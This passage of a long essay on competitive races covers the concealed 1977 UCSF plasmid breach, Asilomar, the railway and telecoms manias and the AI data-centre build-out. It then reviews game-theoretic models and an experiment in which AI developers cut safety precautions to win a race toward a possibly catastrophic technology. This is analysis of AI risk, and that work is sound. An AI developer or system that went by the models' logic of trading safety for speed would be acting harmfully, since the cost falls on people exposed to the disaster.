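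The scientists got a gene into bacteria by attaching it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside the cell. By January 1977 the NIH had certified only two plasmids for use with mammalian genes, and the UCSF team had failed with one of them. Two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed a better one, pBR322. They expected it to be safer too, because it was less likely to pass between bacteria.

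In mid-January the NIH committee approved pBR322 provisionally and asked for more data. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague there phoned Axel Ullrich, who was working on the rat insulin gene. Ullrich had been in the country for six months and did not know that the NIH's director still had to certify the plasmid. Rutter agreed to the experiment without checking. A second young researcher at UCSF, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

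On 4 February Ullrich and others learned that the NIH had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones, but they grew the ones they had and searched them for the insulin gene, and on 2 March Ullrich confirmed that he had found it. The university's biosafety committee later wrote that there was "no satisfactory explanation" for the continued work.

Goodman's notes, which became evidence in a later patent case, show that he contacted the drug company Eli Lilly on 9 March and met Genentech's representatives on 12 March. They offered him shares, and money for salaries and supplies. On 15 March he wrote, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." That week, in an informal call, Rutter told DeWitt Stetten, the NIH's deputy director for science, about the breach. Rutter testified that he had meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich then destroyed the bacteria,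 but Rutter and Goodman sent each other registered letters recording that they had kept the purified DNA.

The NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later Rutter submitted a paper to the journal Science in which the team said it had used pMB9. He and Goodman announced the discovery at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the breach.

The breach became public through Nicholas Wade, a journalist at Science, who phoned the head of the NIH's recombinant DNA office on 9 September. The official had apparently heard nothing about it, although Stetten had known for almost six months. Wade's article appeared on 30 September and quoted the chairman of UCSF's biosafety committee complaining of "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab". A Senate subcommittee held three days of hearings in November, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Regulation of recombinant DNA research*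 (1978). Rutter told the senators that commercial interests had not driven the use of pBR322, and that the university's patent application did not depend on it. The university and the NIH both investigated and took no further action.

In 1990 the university sued Eli Lilly over its insulin patents. In 1995 a district judge found that the data published in 1977 had come at least partly from pBR322, and that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate. Much of the evidence came from Gilbert, who testified for Lilly. He compared four pieces of DNA in the paper with Ullrich's earlier notes and found the same structures. He said that repeating the experiment might produce one of them again, but that the other three should have varied. Gilbert had been a rival in the race and Lilly wanted the patents struck down, so his testimony deserves some suspicion. But Ullrich called a chance match for one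 of the pieces highly unlikely, and the university's expert agreed.

The judge had also refused to enforce the patents, and the university won that point on appeal. Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, accepted that pBR322 "appears to have been used". He held that naming the wrong plasmid did not affect whether the invention deserved a patent, because the method worked with either. The university still lost its claims under the 1977 patent, because the application described the rat gene in detail but gave only a general method for obtaining the human one.

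The team saved about three months by using pBR322 early. Ullrich needed roughly six and a half weeks to get from the phone call to a confirmed gene. If he had waited until 18 April and worked at the same pace with pMB9, he would have finished in early June, or possibly later, because pMB9 was harder to use. Three months could have decided who was first with the rat gene, but could hardly have mattered to diabetics, who needed human insulin and waited years for it.

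The experiment probably endangered nobody. Tests in May showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available, and Cook-Deegan considers the forbidden experiments safer than permitted experiments with other plasmids. The team could not be sure of this in February, but the NIH committee's provisional approval had given it some reason for confidence. The concealment did more harm than the experiment, because officials could not clarify the rule for everyone else while they did not know that two people had misread it.

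Keeping quiet about the breach may also have protected the whole field. Congress was considering bills to regulate gene splicing that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have led to a stricter law, which he believes would have been a serious error. He also thinks an open report of an honest mistake might have strengthened trust in the system. Because Rutter and Goodman did not disclose the breach, the legislators who were supposed to weigh these risks could not do so.

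### Two ways to stay within the rules

Gilbert's group faced tighter limits. The NIH required its highest level of containment, P4, for work with human insulin DNA. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is based, had also halted gene-splicing research while a citizens' committee reviewed it, and lifted the ban only in early 1977. The group eventually took its work to a P4 laboratory in Britain. According to Yi, it cloned only rat genes there.

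Boyer didn't want to work in a P4 laboratory. The strict rules for animal genes existed because natural DNA might carry an unknown virus or other harmful sequence. A gene that chemists built from scratch contained only what they put into it, so lighter rules applied. In February 1977 Boyer approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at the City of Hope Hospital near Los Angeles, who could make such genes. Riggs later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". They produced a small human hormone, somatostatin, in bacteria by December 1977, and human insulin in September 1978. Lilly signed a contract with Genentech, and *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) calls the resulting drug the technique's first commercial health product.

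Genentech therefore won with a method that removed much of the feared hazard, and the rules had helped push it toward that method. But the company also had a link to UCSF's breach of the rules. In March 1977 it was negotiating with Goodman over a gene he had obtained with the uncertified plasmid.

### Why the pause held

In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and several of their leaders had signed the letter. The hazard was specific enough that any biologist could tell which experiments to avoid. The pause lasted only about seven months, and nobody expected to lose the field to competitors by waiting. Cook-Deegan compares the scientists to drivers who "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag".

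After 1976 the NIH could also cut off researchers' funding. The case of Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist, suggests how much this mattered. He called the dangers imaginary, but everyone whom investigators interviewed agreed that he followed the rules. When a required agreement was missing from the NIH's files, the agency held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months until inquiries cleared him. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without proper approval. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. But the NIH imposed no penalty at UCSF, so the threat of losing funding was not reliable.

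The biologists also knew of no military rival. A government that feared a foreign gene-splicing weapon might not have let its scientists wait for a conference. Whether Asilomar is a good model for slowing AI depends partly on how many of these conditions hold for AI companies.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

At the opening session, the biologist David Baltimore said that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer of MIT, who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who should control research, but decided against it. *Dealing With Experts*, from Science for the People, the activist group to which Signer belonged, asked how science policy "could become the province of the people".

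The scientists who wrote the safety rules also had an interest in them, because they wanted to do the experiments. In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, during the moratorium that both men had signed. Cohen said at the time that he would not gain personally from it. Few participants in the safety talks knew of the application, and Berg worried that news of it might derail the talks.

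Defenders of Asilomar can reply that the feared harms, including the epidemics Pollack had worried about, never appeared, even after the NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978 and the work became routine. Because the work stayed safe under looser rules, strict containment cannot be the only reason for its safety. Scientists also found that bacteria exchange genes in nature, which made the artificial combinations less alarming. The critics were right that outsiders should have had a say. But Baltimore's limits on the agenda probably helped, because a meeting that also had to settle eugenics and weapons could hardly have agreed on laboratory rules in under four days.

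The good safety record is evidence only about accidents, not about who should own the technique or what governments might do with it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after Asilomar, so the scientists could reasonably have left the danger of such weapons to diplomats. But the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme, and neither the moratorium nor the NIH's control of grants could constrain it.

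## Investment manias: railways, the internet and AI data centres

Laboratories raced for the insulin gene because only one could be first. The same fear of arriving late can draw hundreds of companies into a new industry at once, as it did with British railways in the 1840s and telecoms in the late 1990s. It now drives much of the spending on AI data centres. People mostly risk money in these manias, and many do so by choice.

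### Why each company joins

A company can have good reasons to hurry. Customers who have organised their work around one supplier's product rarely want to switch, so the first supplier may keep them for years. Managers may also join a boom they privately doubt to protect their reputations. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that a manager who makes the same mistake as everyone else loses little standing, because able people made it too. A manager who wrongly stays out of a boom has no such excuse.

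Suppose two railway companies each make a profit of 10, and either could build a branch into the other's territory. If only one builds, it makes 12 and its rival drops to 4. If both build, they share the same traffic over more track and make 6 each. Each company makes more by building, whatever its rival does. It makes 12 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 6 instead of 4 if the rival builds. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both companies build and make 6, though each would have made 10 if neither had built.

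Each of these companies should build even if it knows exactly what the other plans, so better intelligence would not help them, though it might have helped the Allies in 1942. They need a binding agreement to hold back, or someone with authority over both. Competition law now forbids most agreements of that kind.

But the dilemma depends on enough traffic. If two branches would leave the companies with only 3 each, a company whose rival is certain to build does better to stay out and keep its 4. So whether joining a boom is rational depends on an estimate of demand, which was badly wrong in both the railway and telecoms booms.

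### The railway mania

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament, mainly so it could force landowners to sell. Promoters had to deposit their plans by 30 November to get a hearing in the session that began early the next year. Those who missed the date had to wait another year and might lose the route.

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. The harvests of that year and the next were good, money was cheap, and the existing lines were raising their dividends. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives the mileage that Parliament authorised in each session:

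| Session | Miles authorised |
|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 |
| 1844 | 805 |
| 1845 | 2,700 |
| 1846 | 4,538 |
| 1847 | 1,354 |
| 1848 | 371 |

That makes almost 9,900 miles, nearly five times the existing network. Odlyzko's figures imply that companies had opened roughly half of it by 1852.

Promoters had to deposit their plans by 30 November 1845, a Sunday, for Parliament to consider them in its record session of 1846. That autumn, promoters desperate for anyone with engineering experience were waking students in the middle of the night. *Railway Wonders of the World* describes promoters hiring special trains, coaches and relays of horses to reach the Board of Trade in London before it closed at twelve o'clock. Odlyzko puts the number of schemes at about 800, while Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, count 562 applications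 to Parliament. The difference may come from promoters who deposited plans and then gave up. Share prices had started to fall before the deadline, which made it more pressing, since a scheme without Parliament's approval might not survive another year.

Subscribers to a railway scheme paid a deposit of only 10%, so £2 secured a £20 share, and if the share rose by £2 they had doubled their money. They still owed the other £18, which the company would call for as it built the line. Campbell (2013) argues in *Deriving the railway mania* that these part-paid shares worked like borrowed money. They magnified gains and let investors finance many schemes at once, but the calls pushed prices down when they arrived.

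For a year, the railway department of the Board of Trade had been reviewing schemes and reporting to Parliament on their merits. It reviewed 247 of them, covering nearly 8,000 miles, and wanted Parliament to ration new lines and plan a national network. On 10 July 1845, less than five months before the deadline, the government ended these reports and dissolved the separate committee that ran the department.

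Lord Dalhousie, who announced the decision, insisted that the office had not failed. According to Hansard's *Railways and the Board of Trade*, he told the Lords that the Commons had gone against it in only 15 of 151 cases. But Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain*, report that Parliament ignored 35.5% of its recommendations. The figures are hard to reconcile, though Dalhousie was defending his own department and spoke before the session had finished. The office had access to the plans and no stake in building the lines, but only Parliament could refuse a scheme. It was a partial outside check, like the safety panel that Congress later gave NASA. About a quarter of MPs subscribed for railway shares, although members of the committee judging a bill had to declare that they had no personal interest in it.

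Railway spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the national budget was about £50 million. Campbell and Turner cite an estimate that railway construction took 6.7% of GDP that year. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Dividends fell from 7.0% of the capital invested in 1847 to 2.7% by the end of 1850. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that were issued at £50 and once reached £120, but were worth £20 by late 1849. She could live on the income from her novels, but wrote that the railways had deprived very many people "almost of their daily bread".

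### Whether the investors should have known

Odlyzko thinks that by the middle of 1846 anyone who could do ordinary arithmetic had enough information to foresee the losses. British railways earned £6 million in 1845. He calculates that revenue had to reach about £60 million by 1850 or 1852 to justify what investors were paying for. That was more than a tenth of GDP and about as much as the country paid in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

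In the 1830s, railway promoters hired "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already using the roads and canals, and the resulting forecasts were very accurate. For the new lines of the 1840s, the same method gave a forecast profit of only about 7% on capital, compared with 10 to 15% a decade earlier, but investors decided that the traffic takers were too cautious.

Even the 7% was far too high, because construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30 to 40% lower than planned. A line with a planned cost of £100 would need revenue of £11.67 to earn £7 after running costs of 40%. If revenue were 35% lower, it would get £7.58, and running costs of 50% would leave £3.79. Since the line would have cost £150 to build, the return would be about 2.5%, close to the 2.7% dividend that shareholders got.

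Investors had one good reason to ignore the warnings. Critics had also predicted ruin during a smaller railway mania in the 1830s. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that the earlier mania was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. Ten years later, the success of those who had held on through the pessimism made the new critics look foolish.

The optimists of the 1840s were also nearly right about how large the railways would become. They imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850. The network earned £109 million in 1905 and reached about 24,000 miles only in the early 1920s. The optimists correctly saw that the technology would change the country, but they expected the change half a century too early.

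Campbell and Turner reject the popular view that clergymen and widows threw away their savings. In the lists of subscribers to new companies, women and clergymen supplied only 1.2% of the capital, while merchants supplied 30.7% and the largest 4% of subscribers supplied half. However, the list for the peak year leaves out everyone who subscribed less than £2,000, and none of the lists show who later bought the shares. When Campbell and Turner traced the shareholders of the Great Western, an established line, they found that women and inexperienced investors were more likely than merchants to have bought near the top of the market and still hold their shares after prices fell.

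Experience did not protect everyone either, since the investors Odlyzko describes include Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, takes a middle position, finding that investors predicted the next changes in dividends well and acted sensibly on those predictions, but could not forecast further ahead. Someone who subscribed for railway shares in early 1845 and sold them on the first day of trading often made a large profit, whether or not the railway later succeeded.

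The managers of the established railways are easier to defend. In 1843 the London and South Western had a monopoly on the 80-mile journey from London to Southampton. By 1850 a passenger could take a rival's trains as far as Basingstoke, and the whole journey was only eight miles longer. Campbell and Turner compared the actual networks of 1850 with what would have happened if the established companies had not expanded and rivals had built the new lines. The established companies would have faced more competition. Companies with larger networks also earned higher returns in 1850, but full profit figures survive for only 17 companies, and stronger companies may have found it easier to grow. Campbell and Turner conclude that expansion was a prisoner's dilemma and not a failure of management.

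Odlyzko's account and Campbell and Turner's can both be right, because managers and investors faced different choices. A railway manager could not stop rivals from building, so it may have been sensible to build a poor branch line before someone else did. An outside investor could have bought government bonds instead. The prisoner's dilemma therefore explains why old companies expanded, but Odlyzko's explanation, that investors badly overestimated the traffic, better explains why thousands of people put money into new ones.

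### Doubling every hundred days

In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre across the United States than anyone needed, partly because they believed a false estimate of how fast internet traffic was growing. UUNET, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom and one of the largest carriers of internet traffic, estimated that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998) stated this as fact in its introduction and credited the estimate to UUNET in a later chapter. Publication in an official report gave the claim more authority than a company's sales talk would have had.

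Odlyzko's *Internet growth* identifies others who relied on the claim that traffic was doubling every few months. A former head of the Federal Communications Commission wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, a network company that sold fibre capacity, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He offered this as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand in the next few years.

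The claim had been true for a short time. Traffic did grow about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but from 1997 it only doubled each year. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 12.5 in a year. At that rate, traffic would have grown nearly 25,000-fold over the four years from 1997 to 2000, but it grew about sixteenfold. A company that planned its network on UUNET's figure would have expected about 1,500 times as much traffic as there was at the end of 2000.

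Odlyzko shows how anyone could have caught the error in the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. If traffic had grown at that rate since the end of 1994, by the end of 2000 each of 500 million users would have been transferring about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could transfer at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

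*The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) gave the correct growth rate, about 100% a year, in October 1998, well before the crash. Engineers at rival networks knew which customers they were winning and how much equipment their suppliers were delivering. According to a summary of their recollections in NANOG's *off-topic*, they could therefore be fairly certain that UUNET was not growing at the rate it claimed, but they did not discuss this in public. Most carriers kept their traffic figures secret, so outsiders could not check the claim directly, as with the missile gap.

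The false growth figure also strengthened the fear of being late. Odlyzko points out that if the internet really had grown sixteenfold every year, the first company into any market might have become unbeatable, and no price would have been too high for getting there first. Yet Google entered web search after several established rivals, when Yahoo thought search unimportant enough to leave to outside suppliers. Google's success is only one case, but it shows that the early companies had not locked in their customers as firmly as investors assumed.

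American companies spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre, and European phone companies spent a similar sum on licences for 3G mobile networks. The licence fees went to governments, so taxpayers gained some of what the shareholders lost. The Nasdaq index, which held most of the new internet companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 after an accounting fraud.

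Sceptics also made bad forecasts. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey told the phone company AT&T to expect 800,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000, but the actual number was more than 100 million. A company that always waits for proof of demand will sometimes miss a market of that size.

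### The AI build-out

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, told analysts on an earnings call in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. Even if Alphabet overbuilt, he added, the equipment would last a long time and the company could use it for other things. In a BBC interview in November 2025, he said the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that he thought no company, including Alphabet, would be immune if it collapsed.

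Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that AI might turn out to be a bubble, and cited railways and fibre as precedents. He thought wasting "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but being late would be worse. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, the company would be unprepared for what he considered the most important technology in history.

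This is a decisive-moment belief in commercial form, and it depends heavily on how much being late would cost. Suppose that overspending wastes $200 billion if the technology comes slowly, and being late costs $1,000 billion if it comes fast. If q is the chance that it comes fast, heavy spending is the better choice when

q × 1,000 > (1 − q) × 200,

which means that q must be above one in six. If a late company can catch up, so that being late costs only $100 billion, q must be above two in three. Zuckerberg gave a figure for the waste but none for the cost of being late, and Google's own history in search suggests that this cost can be small.

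The companies have acted on what their leaders said. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, published by Fortune in October 2026, lists their planned capital spending for this year: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. The total is a little over 2% of the American economy, about a third of the share that railway building took up in Britain in 1847.

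Their promises for later years are much larger. Bloomberg counts more than $3 trillion in future commitments by those four companies and Oracle, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more on operations and investment than they take in and have to cover the difference from savings or by borrowing.

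David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, asked in *AI's $600B Question* (2024) how much revenue would justify the spending. He doubled Nvidia's expected annual rate of AI chip sales, $150 billion, because chips were only about half the cost of running a data centre, then doubled the result because the companies that rent the computing power need a profit margin. If the second doubling is applied to this year's $740 billion, the equipment must eventually bring in almost $1.5 trillion, or about $300 billion a year if it lasts five years. Next year's purchases will require additional revenue.

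OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's December article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*. OpenAI describes itself as growing rapidly. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

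These figures are not conclusive. OpenAI is only one seller of AI, and the large technology companies also use AI to improve their advertising and cloud services, where its contribution is hard to isolate. OpenAI's quarterly revenue was almost three times what it was a year earlier, while British railways took seven years after 1845 to grow two and a half times. Two flat months are also too few to show a trend. Odlyzko showed that railway investors were counting on more money than the British public could plausibly spend on travel. Nobody has an equally strong argument about AI, because nobody knows how much work it will take over or what people will pay for that.

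### Who bears the losses

People who understand an investment and lose their own money have taken a large risk, but not a reckless one in the sense that applies to Trinity or Apollo 1, because they agreed to the risk and would have kept the profits. Their consent means much less if someone gave them false figures. George Hudson, the best-known railway chairman of the 1840s, hid the weakness of his lines with what Odlyzko calls "creative accounting". Investors who bought telecoms shares because of UUNET's estimate had not agreed to the risk they were really taking. Customers of the crypto exchange FTX, who lost access to their deposits when it collapsed in 2022, had not even meant to invest in FTX.

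Some of the harm fell on people outside the railway boom. Britain had a severe financial crisis in 1847, and The Times described a fight to the death "between railways and trade" for the available money. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, attributes the crisis more to a failed harvest. Food imports drained the Bank of England's gold, the Bank tightened credit, and traders who had bet on high food prices lost money when prices fell. Railway spending probably made the shortage of money worse, but it also paid many workers' wages. Odlyzko takes seriously the argument that this spending spared Britain the depression that struck the rest of Europe, and so perhaps the revolutions of 1848.

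The AI build-out also puts some of its costs and risks on people who did not choose it. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of the largest American electricity market, attributed billions of dollars in higher power costs to data centres in 2025, and households pay part of that. Anyone with a pension in an index fund owns shares in these companies, usually without having thought about AI. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so shareholders who disagree with him can sell their shares but cannot outvote him. Large spending commitments may also make it harder for an AI company to delay a product over safety concerns, which could affect people with no financial connection to the company.

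Railways and fibre stayed useful after their investors had lost money. In 1855 The Economist called the railways a mechanical honour to the country but commercially "great failures". Later internet companies used fibre that others had gone bankrupt laying. Pichai's defence of overbuilding depends on data centres staying useful too, and their buildings and power connections may. Trains could still run through an 1847 railway cutting in 1905, but companies typically write off AI chips in their accounts over about five or six years. If demand arrives ten years late, the chips will be nearly worthless.

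### Which safeguards worked

Public warnings did little to curb investment. The Times attacked the new railway schemes from July 1845, and The Economist began a detailed critique that October. Odlyzko thinks the most influential critics may even have encouraged investment, because they warned of the wrong danger. They argued that construction would drain capital from the rest of the economy, and hardly anyone still asked whether enough passengers would come. Investors could accept this argument and conclude that their shares would recover once construction ended.

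The Board of Trade screened railway schemes at the right time, before companies had spent the money, but the government abandoned the screening just before the largest wave of schemes. In April 1846, according to Hansard, a speaker in the Lords blamed the office's "precaution and mystery" for the jealousy it had aroused, and wanted a new board that would work in public. A stronger office might not have chosen well. Odlyzko (2016) argues that central planners would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because few people in the 1840s understood how railways would affect the economy. But a limit on the number of lines approved each year would have required much less foresight than a national plan, and would have given investors time to see how the first new lines performed.

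The most effective measure came during the crisis of 1847, when the government told the Bank of England to lend in breach of a law that tied the banknotes it could issue to its gold. The panic ended without a large payment from taxpayers. This protected trade but could not help railway shareholders, whose money was already in half-finished lines. Reform after the telecoms crash also came late. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. This makes fraud like WorldCom's riskier for executives, but it does not stop honest ones from believing a bad forecast.

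British investors lost money in the railway mania of the 1840s, but about fifteen years later they joined another. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes this later boom, which added about as much track as the earlier one. Opaque accounts and looser government regulation made it possible.

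## What models and experiments show about racing

In the historical cases, rivalry was mixed with war, politics and money, so it is hard to tell how much of the danger rivalry caused. Theorists isolate its effect with mathematical models, in which sensible players can end up taking risks that none of them wants. There have been fewer experiments on people, and their results so far are weak.

### The Armstrong model

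Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI matters.

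A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Much of the decisive-moment belief is built into the model, because only one team can win and the loser never gets another chance.

The maximum capability µ determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Taking full precautions lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 10, that point seldom matters because skill usually decides the race. The worst team can beat the best one if µ is 0.5 and the worst takes no precautions while the best takes them all.

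Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.

### Two teams in numbers

If two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 turn out to have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, their choices depend on what they know.

If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose full safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. The teams' scores are then 0.5 and 0.2, and the stronger team wins safely.

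If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker 0.6. The stronger team wins again, but with a 25% chance of disaster.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader knows it is 0.3 ahead. Its rival could drop all precautions and score 1.2, so the leader must cut its own safety to 0.3 to match that score. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

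The stronger team wins every time, so cutting corners only makes the AI more dangerous. But if the leader alone insisted on full safety, it would score 0.5, and the rival could beat it with a safety level of 0.69. An enforceable agreement on full safety would remove the risk without changing the winner.

Knowing the rival's position can also make a race safer. If the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.4, a leader who knew both could afford full safety, because even a reckless rival could not catch up. A leader who knew only its own capability would accept a 5% risk. But close races are common enough in this example to outweigh the distant ones. With µ = 2, the average chances of disaster over all possible capabilities are:

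| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The order of the last two rows can reverse. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know both teams' capabilities. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but few real laboratories are that ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers came close, because nobody knew how hard the problem was.

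This complicates Belfield's advice to check that a race is real before joining it. Finding a rival just behind may make both sides more reckless. But every team in the model is racing, so the result doesn't count against checking whether a rival has given up, as Germany largely had by 1942.

### Luck and desperate laggards

In the Armstrong model even a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If a state's score is ahead by d, then

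chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning if m is 1, and 95% if m is 10. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, so it usually takes more care. In their main example, knowing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if m is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. The surprising result of 2013 therefore depends on small leads nearly settling the race.

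It is hard to say which real races are like that. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. Their historical examples are less convincing. They explain the American missile build-up as a state's response to privately thinking it was far behind. But the states in their model have correct beliefs about the range of rivals they might face, and the Air Force did not. They also argue that physicists published freely while success looked uncertain and became secretive around 1940 as it came to look likely, but the outbreak of war explains this change at least as well.

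*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. Each can use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. In the model, a close race is the most dangerous kind if the states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is too weak to win even by gambling. But a capable laggard that badly fears losing will use technology it barely understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can compete without gambling.

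Safety research can backfire in this model. Suppose a state refuses to use a weapon that has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but would accept 15%. Research that lowers the risk to 15% then raises the actual chance of disaster from zero to 15%, because the state now uses the weapon. If the state would have used the weapon even at 20%, the same research makes everyone safer.

### Whether rivals can see each other stop

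Teams in the Armstrong model choose once and can't respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms, each of which advances until it decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the danger to both. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going on, there is a point beyond which neither will continue. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and want to stop too.

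If the news travels too slowly, both may carry on until disaster is certain, although each would have stopped if it had known the other would. The Allies had a similar problem with Germany's 1942 decision. Faster news doesn't always help, because when firms partly doubt each other's good sense, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety research can keep up. At intermediate levels of danger, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to sustain if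 firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Information about a rival's ability can have the opposite effect to information about its conduct. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a leader a reason to cut corners, but a firm that can see its rival slowing down has a reason to slow down too.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between AI firms. When the number of firms is above a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. In the same model, a firm that can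 credibly commit to going slower gives its rivals a reason to slow down as well.

### A race played for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a simple race. They analysed 338 participants. In each round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, without seeing the other's choice. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

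An unsafe move also earned more immediately. It earned 2.4 units against a safe rival, compared with 1 for a safe move, and 2 units against an unsafe rival, compared with 0.6. But a winner who had made unsafe moves might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

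Two players who always played safe could expect about 59 units each. If both always played unsafe, each could expect 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and only 7 in the 90% group. Two unsafe players could therefore expect far less than two safe ones in the two riskier groups, but players in those groups still chose unsafe play about 56% of the time.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the data supported neither. They had expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and had expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves.

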